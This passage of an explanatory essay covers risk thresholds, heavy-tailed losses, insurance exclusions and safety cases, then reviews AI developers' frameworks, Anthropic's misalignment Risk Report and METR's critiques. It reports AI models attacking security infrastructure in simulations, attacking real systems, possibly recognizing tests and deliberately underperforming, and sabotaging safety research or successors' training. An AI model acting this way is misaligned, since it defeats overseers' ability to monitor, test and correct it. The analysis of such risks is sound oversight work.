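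If the true chance of the fire is 1 in 2,000 and the wall still prevents nine fires in ten, the wall is worth ten times as much. The value of preventing a death is also disputed. The British government's figure, £1.83 million in 2016, came from a survey of 167 people, and some researchers think it should be about ten times higher.

For these reasons, HSE does not let a company rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. It starts from established good practice, so a dangerous machine needs a guard even if someone uses it for only a minute. A new technology may have no established good practice, and then the decision depends more on the uncertain calculation. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, but said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework.

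The ALARP test also covers only whether another precaution is worth its cost. A company that has taken every worthwhile precaution may still be running an enormous risk, so the test can't replace an upper limit on risk.

### Heavy tails

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if a few extreme events account for much of the total. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that a loss is larger than x is

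P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest loss and α is the exponent. If m is $1 million and α is 1, one loss in 10 is above $10 million, one in 100 is above $100 million, and so on.

Losses between $10 million and $100 million are then a tenth as common as losses between $1 million and $10 million, but ten times as large on average. Each tenfold range therefore adds the same amount to the mean, about $2.3 million, so the mean is infinite if losses have no upper limit. Each range adds more than the one before if the exponent α is below 1, and less if it is above 1, in which case the mean is finite and equals αm/(α − 1).

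The damage from any real accident is limited, so the mean loss is finite, but it can depend heavily on the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 1, the mean is $5.6 million if losses are capped at $100 million and $14.8 million if they are capped at $1 trillion. A company with 100 losses on record has probably never had one above $150 million, so it can't tell from its past average which limit is right. That average will tend to rise as the company records more losses, even if the danger stays the same.

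The average of past losses can mislead even when the mean is finite. With an exponent of 1.1, the worst 1% of losses account for about two-thirds of the total, and a record of 50 losses has a 61% chance of containing none of those worst losses.

In 2010 Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found that the number of people affected by a data breach followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. If so, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average size of past breaches is a poor guide to the damage to expect. But in 2016 Benjamin Edwards and colleagues found that breach sizes fitted a lognormal distribution well, which is also heavy-tailed but has a finite mean. The two distributions can be similar over the range of past breaches but give very different forecasts for larger ones.

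### Why insurers cap or exclude some losses

Insurers can cover house fires because there are many of them, they mostly happen independently, and the yearly total is fairly steady. Insurers have trouble when they can't estimate the average loss, or when one event could produce claims from thousands of customers. In those cases, they limit what they will pay or exclude the danger altogether. Home insurance, for example, generally excludes war and nuclear accidents.

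In the example where losses can reach $1 trillion, an insurer that pays at most $100 million per loss would pay $5.6 million on average. The customer, the victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $9.2 million. An affordable premium therefore doesn't show that the total risk is small. Since 1957, American law has capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, now at about $16 billion, but the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident would do.

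Insurers have begun to treat AI in a similar way. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Some insurers do cover AI, including Munich Re, which has offered insurance against the failure of AI products since 2018.

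Insurers may exclude AI from a policy because they have little data on its risks, so an exclusion doesn't prove that AI is especially dangerous. But a company that uses an AI agent should check whether its existing policy covers the agent's mistakes.

### Limits, costs and benefits, or precaution?

People who favor numerical limits argue that everyone has a right to some protection, however much others would gain by endangering them. Without a limit, a company could justify putting a few villagers in great danger because millions of customers would each save a little money. The main objection is that a limit applies regardless of what it costs to meet, and the money might have saved more lives elsewhere. HSE adds that limits often lead assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases.

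Cost-benefit analysis is meant to prevent that kind of waste. If one department spends £10 million to prevent a death on the railways while another refuses to spend £1 million to prevent one on the roads, moving the money would save ten lives for each one lost. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that consistent values for preventing deaths would lead to more protection where it is worth the cost and less where it isn't. But the method needs an estimate of the average loss, and for a danger with a heavy tail, this estimate may depend on a guess about the worst case. The method also sets no upper limit on risk, though HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

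The case for precaution is strongest when the worst outcome is ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover. A civilization that runs a 1% risk of ruin every year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, whatever it gains in the meantime. People can't learn from ruin as they do from ordinary accidents. Supporters of precaution therefore want whoever introduces something that could cause ruin to prove that it is safe. British regulators have occasionally taken this approach to much smaller dangers, as when they banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because they could not be confident that any method of controlling it would work.

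Precaution is hard to apply because almost any choice, including doing nothing, could conceivably lead to ruin. If AI could help stop a terrible pandemic, refusing to develop it might be the more dangerous choice. Supporters of precaution therefore have to say how plausible a path to ruin must be to justify precaution, which means relying on the probabilities they hoped to avoid.

Cost-benefit analysis, with a limit on the risk to any one customer, suits the billing agent's leaks well because they are fairly frequent and limited in size, and the company can compensate the victims. It works much less well for a technology that could do irreversible harm to millions of people. Precaution is more justified in that case, provided that someone can describe a credible way the harm could happen.

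### Thresholds for AI

The developers of the most capable AI models mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for how likely it is to cause harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers severe harm, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It sorts models into three tiers for each of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model, but has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation of people. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 2 model could give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, and a Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one.

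This approach has a practical advantage because developers can test what a model can do before they release it, whereas the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out. OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. It says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, and releases a model only if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", but its criteria for accepting risk don't include a maximum probability. HSE, which also uses 50 deaths as a marker, specifies a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for it.

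OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such decision. Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In tests that tried to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this 56% of the time and Astra never did.

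OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The results are evidence that Astra's safeguards are better than its predecessor's, but they don't show how often severe harm would happen. That depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try again, and how many of their attempts the other safeguards stop.

OpenAI also made the decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

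European rules don't state a tolerable probability either. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold based on size rather than danger. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and can follow a 2025 code of practice that asks them to define their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act requires the risk from high-risk systems to be "acceptable" but doesn't define the term. NIST leaves the level of acceptable risk to organizations, communities and regulators.

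In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that developers decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that to work out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Nobody can yet verify that a model's yearly chance of causing 50 deaths is below 1 in 5,000. But if a company published such a figure, other people could at least see how much risk it was prepared to impose on them, and object.

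### Who should decide?

HSE's 1988 document followed a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that public opinion underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE's parent commission invited comments on the document and published all of them. HSE wrote that the people who have to bear a risk, and not experts alone, should make the final judgment about whether it is tolerable.

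In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper mainly about military uses of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have set their own risk limits because public bodies have not agreed on any. They say these groups have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker limits. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, the engineer who compared voluntary and involuntary risks, that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring risk.

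The charge that thresholds have been weakened is strongest for weapons and critical infrastructure, where demanding standards already exist. General-purpose chatbots had no agreed threshold to weaken. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on the comparison alone. But driverless cars replace human drivers, so ignoring the comparison could leave more people injured.

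In October 2026, van Lier and colleagues proposed three conditions for accepting the remaining risk from autonomous robots. The risk must be limited, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is, whether people can reverse it, and who is exposed. Someone must be able to justify the risk publicly, including to the people who bear it. And the judgment that the risk is acceptable must stay open to revision, because conditions change. For example, playground equipment that was safe when it was installed may burn children in hotter summers.

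Under these conditions, a frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, but a low probability does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable. This corrects some of the faults of judging risk by expected loss or by limits on individual risk. But the proposal gives no numbers, so two careful people could apply it to the same robot and disagree. It also doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

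Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that AI developers choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and then judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but decides for itself what those levels are. The international standard for safety terms defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, judged by society's current values. Singhal therefore says that the developers' frameworks provide security, meaning that they keep a model within boundaries set by its owner, but do not establish that the whole system is safe.

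Singhal accepts that the safeguards are necessary and leaves open how well they work, so the objection doesn't rule out that a developer has made a model very safe. It does show that the developer's approval is weak evidence that the model is very safe, because the developer loses money by withholding approval.

Developers reply that their frameworks already cover more than the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at every stage from research to release. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside organizations that will independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments for common rules and for public institutions that can test models before release.

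OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that earlier models did not have. That is a fair reason not to promise a precise failure rate, but a weaker reason to go ahead, since a nuclear operator who couldn't show that a reactor was safe enough would not get a license.

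Outside assessors can answer part of Singhal's objection by checking whether a safeguard works as well as OpenAI believes. They can't say whether the remaining risk is tolerable until someone has decided how much risk to accept. In Britain, ministers made that decision for the installations at Canvey Island after a debate in Parliament, and the companies that owned the tanks had to comply with it.

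## Writing the argument for safety and having it challenged

British ministers could decide how much risk to tolerate at Canvey Island, but somebody else had to show that the tanks stayed within that limit. The usual way to show this is with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases became common in Britain after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that the operator of every platform write a safety case and submit it to a regulator.

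An inspector with a list of rules can check only for dangers the rule-makers foresaw. A safety case can cover a technology that has no rules yet, because the operator has to work out what could go wrong and explain why the safeguards are enough. The drawback is that the operator also chooses the argument and wants it to succeed.

### The parts of a safety case

A short case for the billing agent might look like this:

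| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The current version of the agent, answering billing questions with its present tools, leaks a record in at most 1 of every 100,000 replies |
| Subclaims | The tests resemble real billing email; the detector notices leaks; outsiders can't trick the agent into leaking |
| Evidence | 300,000 tests without a leak; a trial in which the detector found all 300 planted leaks; a report from hired attackers |
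| Assumptions | The software identifies each customer correctly; no second copy of the records is within the agent's reach |
| Known doubts | The agent may recognize some tests and behave better in them |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A new version or tool; a planted leak that the detector misses; more than 10 leaks in a million real replies |

The 300,000 tests support the main claim only if they resemble real email and the detector works. A critic who refutes either subclaim therefore undermines the case without disputing any test results. One good reason to set out the parts of the argument separately is that it makes this kind of criticism easier.

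The company should write the last row before the agent goes into use, because afterwards people will be tempted to explain away a bad result, as NASA's managers did with the damaged O-rings.

### How confidence shrinks

Suppose a case needs eight claims to be true, and its author is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95^8, or about 66%. An author who wants to be 95% confident in the whole case has to be about 99.4% confident in each claim.

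If the claims are connected, the chance that all eight are true could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It is 60% if no two claims can be false together, because the eight 5% chances of error then add up to 40%, and 95% if the claims are either all true or all false.

Claims often rest on the same premise. Suppose all eight claims about the billing agent depend on its logs being complete, and the company is 80% sure that they are. It can't be more than 80% confident in the whole case, however good the rest of the evidence is. If each claim is 99% likely when the logs are complete, confidence in the case is 0.8 × 0.99^8, or 74%. Raising all eight claims to 99.9% would increase this to only 79%, while checking the logs until the company was 95% sure they were complete would increase it to 88%.

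These figures measure confidence in the argument. The agent might still be safe enough if one of the claims were false.

### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an official review of the loss, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air pipe.

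The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers like this one. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE presented the work as finished in 2004 without telling its customer, the Ministry of Defence, that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

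The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it looked. The Air Force had added refueling in flight only in 1982, so the early years of the record covered a different design. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having people who know the system write them. He also recommended calling them "risk cases", since the old name encouraged authors to start from the conclusion that the system was safe.

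### Looking for evidence against the case

Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Even an honest and careful engineer who has to show that a system is safe will collect favorable test results and may overlook unfavorable ones. Leveson wanted engineers to try instead to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that hardly anyone had compared safety cases with other ways of regulating safety.

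Supporters of safety cases have responded by building the search for contrary evidence into the method. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed listing the possible "defeaters" of each claim, meaning reasons it might be false, and trying to rule them out. For example, the billing company may claim that its filter stops wrong attachments. But the filter might fail to read scanned pages, be off during updates, or confuse two customers with the same name. The company tests each possibility, and any it can't rule out stays in the case as a known doubt.

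An author can list only the defeaters that come to mind, and may prefer the ones that are easy to rule out. A case therefore also needs a reviewer who has nothing to gain from its success. The Nimrod safety case nominally had a reviewer, so having one is not enough. The reviewer also needs time to read the case, access to the evidence behind it, and freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, describes an internal and an outside review of the company's safety case. A separate team inside Anthropic, with access to all the same information, checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR, the outside reviewer, received a fuller version than the public did and could ask many parts of the company for information. Both reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

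### Anthropic's Risk Report as an argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies this approach to the company's most capable models as of July 15. These were Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally. In one section, Anthropic argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing ends its developers didn't intend.

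Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear in many situations and so probably in tests, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations that tests might miss. Anthropic's safety argument has eight claims, and Mowshowitz responded to each.

| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight | Probably true for now |
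| 2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if only catastrophes count |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Agrees, but doubts some of the arguments |
| 4. The expected harm from unnoticed, context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but the arguments are weak |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Doubts several of the arguments |
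| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment | Disagrees |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen | Disagrees |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose is low | Would guess so, but it isn't obvious |

Multiplying the confidences in the eight claims would understate the strength of this argument, because some of the claims back each other up. Claim 3 is that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and Claim 6 is that safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe if Claim 3 were wrong. A catastrophe of this kind would require both pervasive misalignment and a failure of the safeguards.

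But both claims depend on Claim 1, because covert capabilities would be a common cause of failure for both protections. Anthropic hasn't observed severe, pervasive misalignment, but this is good evidence only if the company would have noticed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being pervasively misaligned and the safeguards have a 30% chance of failing to cope. The combined risk is 0.6%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, in which case the two figures would be 20% and 90%. The total risk nearly quadruples to about 2.3%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

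Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Much of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, and Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it. Other evidence reassures him somewhat, and he too thinks the claim is probably true. Extra checking would still be most valuable for this claim.

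Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because if pervasive misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic would be badly wrong about its models and unlikely to have the right safeguards ready. The objection to Claim 7 is that Anthropic drew its evidence from eight routes to catastrophe that it had specifically thought about how to handle, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or corrupting its successors' training data. Its success with those eight is a poor guide to how it would handle a route it hasn't thought of.

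The report also includes a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude warned that a company that knows which tests it will use may shape its models to do well on them. A model can't be the only judge of whether models hide things, but people can check an objection like this one themselves.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. When it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company also revised its earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons from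 very low to low after discovering the gap in its classifiers.

Anthropic raised its risk rating in response to bad news, as a safety case should lead a company to do. But it also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it chose "low" because it was less certain. Mowshowitz finds the "low" rating hard to reconcile with Claim 8. The total risk can't be lower than the risk from deliberate misalignment, which is part of it and which Anthropic itself rates only as "low".

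Mowshowitz leans towards calling the risk medium. Nobody can settle whether "low" or "medium" is right, because the words have no agreed probabilities. It is also unclear what would change the rating again. For one of the eight routes, Anthropic wrote that it believed a defense was possible and that it would invest in one if required. Mowshowitz asked it to say in advance when a defense would be required.

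Some relevant evidence also remained to be assessed in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins but defers the incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported.

### METR's reviews

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments in 2026. It agreed with the company's conclusion each time, but often not with the reasons. In March, for example, METR (2026) accepted a "very low" rating for the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 but called several subclaims weak.

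METR's review in May examined whether an Anthropic model could automate research and development, which might dangerously speed up progress in AI or other technologies. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe as very low. The model had scored near the maximum on most of the company's relevant tests, so they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

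METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people often answer such questions inaccurately. Even if all 16 people had said the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who thought it could would be 17%. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR added that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a danger the argument left out.

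METR, which had also seen some unpublished material, wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

The October review covered the eight claims about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

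METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. It also wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

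A model that is safe because its abilities are limited becomes less safe as those abilities grow, whereas a good barrier might also hold against its successor. If METR is right, the "low" rating applies to the models of July 2026 and provides little reassurance about the next ones.

### Just under the threshold

METR had much more information for the two papers it published on November 5, because Anthropic had given it a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI's own contribution.

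Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

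The public statement may have been true, but a difference of 1.5% would matter only if Anthropic could measure its own speed that precisely, and a reader would have assumed a wider margin. The public report did express less confidence in this conclusion than before. OpenAI counts a model as having crossed one of its thresholds unless the company can rule that out, and that rule would have led to the opposite conclusion here.

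METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

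Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger under review. But without publication, other scientists can't check how METR interpreted the evidence. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust them to judge hard scientific questions correctly. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also thinks that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should therefore spend more time producing new evidence than checking the companies' arguments.

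### How independent is the reviewer?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

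A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the team has six members and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of the team's analysis. These terms are better than those of the October review, although the company can still redact confidential details.

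METR's published criticisms are some evidence that friendship has not made it lenient. The discovery of the fourth break-in showed that its requests can also be useful before it reaches a verdict. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. If METR had concluded in November that the risk was high, it could have told the public, but unlike a nuclear regulator, it could not have stopped Anthropic from using the models.

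OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe safety cases as an aspiration, in line with the company's view that arguments about AI can't yet be as rigorous as those about aircraft or reactors. An incomplete case is still useful if it lists its gaps, because outsiders can then see which claims have no evidence. It becomes misleading if the company relies on it to release a model and readers assume that a "safety case" meets the nuclear industry's standards.

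In November, OpenAI named four organizations to assess its models from inside the company. All four are less likely to miss a problem than a single assessor would be. But one of them, METR, also reviews Anthropic, so a gap in its methods could affect how both companies' models are judged. Readers of the new assessments will need to know what METR disclosed about its work at Anthropic, including what the assessors could see and who could edit their findings.

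### When managing risk becomes an end in itself

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) studied the history of industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* and argue that people often knew about the hazards beforehand but didn't act on them. One warning sign is that an organization keeps doing risk management for its own sake after it has stopped reducing risk. Others are constant rush, a culture in which nobody wants to hear bad news, and a readiness to accept a manufacturer's claim that a part will almost never fail. Accepting such a claim without checking it creates a false sense of control.

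Their example of bad evidence is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. As with the Nimrod, the good record came from an aircraft that wasn't quite the same. The airliner's version of the subsystem differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

Kroll and colleagues include audits and documentation of AI models among the rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. This description is too sweeping for METR's reviews, which found a miscounted survey answer and a threshold that Anthropic may have crossed. But correcting a document makes a model safer only if somebody then changes the model, its safeguards or its use. Kroll and colleagues suggest giving safety staff senior positions, rewarding persistent critics, and examining near misses as critically as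 accidents.

### A reviewer's checklist

These questions apply to any safety case, whether it covers an aircraft, a reactor or a billing agent.

| Question | Answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence come from this version, in this use? | It comes from an earlier version or a similar product |
| Which premise supports the most claims? | One that the author has barely tested |
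| How confident is the author in each claim, and in all of them together? | The author gives only words such as "low" |
| Who tried to prove the case wrong? | Nobody, or only the people who wrote it |
| Which hazards remain open? | The summary calls the work complete, but the appendix lists open hazards |
| Do the original data match the summary? | The author counted missing answers as favorable ones |
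| How close is the result to the limit? | Closer than anyone can measure |
| What did earlier reviewers see, and who could cut their findings? | They saw only the finished report, or they don't say |
| Did those reviewers accept the argument or only the conclusion? | They agreed for reasons that won't apply to the next version |
| What observation would withdraw the case, and who would act on it? | Nobody has named one |
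| What has the organization changed because of the case? | Only the document |

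## Telling people what risk remains

Most of the billing company's customers will read at most a paragraph about the agent's safety, though a reviewer may spend weeks on the safety case. That paragraph has to help customers decide whether to let the agent handle their records, and what to do if it leaks one. It can fail by frightening them or by reassuring them too much. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025) sets a similar standard for disaster warnings, which should give people information they can use to protect themselves.

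### Words such as "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes probabilities with a fixed list of terms. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the terms this way. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, then gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the scientists meant.

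Among the 65 people who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, and about half gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%. Another 67 people could open the IPCC's list of definitions, but only 6% of them gave a range for "very likely" that fitted its definition of above 90%. The test is strict, since an answer of "85% to 95%" would fail it, but people's best guesses were also too close to the middle of the scale. Readers tend to assume that everyone else understands the words as they do, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication".

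Readers did better when the sentence itself gave a numerical range next to the word. A later study in 24 countries led to the same advice, according to Fordham University. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that people who read only the words may underestimate how likely and how severe some effects of climate change are. For an IPCC (2016) meeting, he advised scientists to narrow the standard range when their data justify it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

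Words can also make a danger seem more common than it is. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues asked 120 people who took statins about the drugs' side effects. Those who read that constipation was "common" guessed on average that 34% of users would get it, while those who read the actual rate, 2.5%, guessed 8%.

Two phrases can suggest about the same probability but direct people's attention differently. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, people thought "unlikely" meant about 19% and "there is a small probability" about 15%. When asked to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 43% of those who read "a small probability". Those who read "unlikely" were also twice as likely to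 think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues.

Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". But in another of the eight experiments, the phrasing made no clear difference to how concerned people were. For a danger people should prepare for, "a small probability, about 15%" is probably the better wording.

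### Counting cases

Suppose the billing agent leaks a record in 1 reply in 10,000. An alarm catches 90% of the leaks but also flags 1% of harmless replies. Fewer than 1 flagged reply in 100 is then a leak, though many people would guess that a flagged reply probably is one. Counts make this easier to see. Of 100,000 replies, 10 leak a record, and the alarm flags 9 of those along with about 1,000 harmless ones.

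The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies. In 1998 he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 48 doctors problems of this kind about medical tests. The doctors answered 10% of the problems correctly with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement, from 4% to 24%. Natural frequencies help, but most people still get the answer wrong, so a company should work out the final figure for its readers.

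Readers also need to know the original risk when they are told how much it has changed. In 1995 British officials warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. Gigerenzer points out that the risk rose from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

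### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organizations sometimes don't report uncertainty because they expect people to trust them less for admitting it. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some people read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed. Others also read either a numerical range or a sentence saying the true figure might be higher or lower. The range reduced trust only slightly, and less than the vague sentence did.

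In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced messages at least as much, and those who were neutral or opposed beforehand trusted them more. But people who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported nuclear power more strongly than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the message less. So an organization that mainly wants support still has a reason to use persuasive messages.

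These experiments measured trust soon after people read a message. An organization also has to keep people's trust after something goes wrong, which will presumably be harder if it promised no failures than if it gave an honest range for the risk.

### Micromorts and 100-year floods

A micromort is a one in a million chance of death. Ronald Howard, who studied decision-making at Stanford University, proposed the unit so that people could compare small risks without writing strings of zeros. American skydivers faced about 8 micromorts a jump between 2000 and 2016. HSE's limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, equals 100 micromorts. If the average chance of dying in a year is 1 in 100, a person faces an average of about 27 micromorts a day from all causes.

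A micromort figure means little without an activity or a period. Someone who makes 100 jumps a year at 8 micromorts each accumulates 800 micromorts a year, and has about a 1.6% chance of dying from a jump over 20 years. The unit also leaves out injuries. An average of 27 micromorts a day combines the risks of healthy students and people in their nineties.

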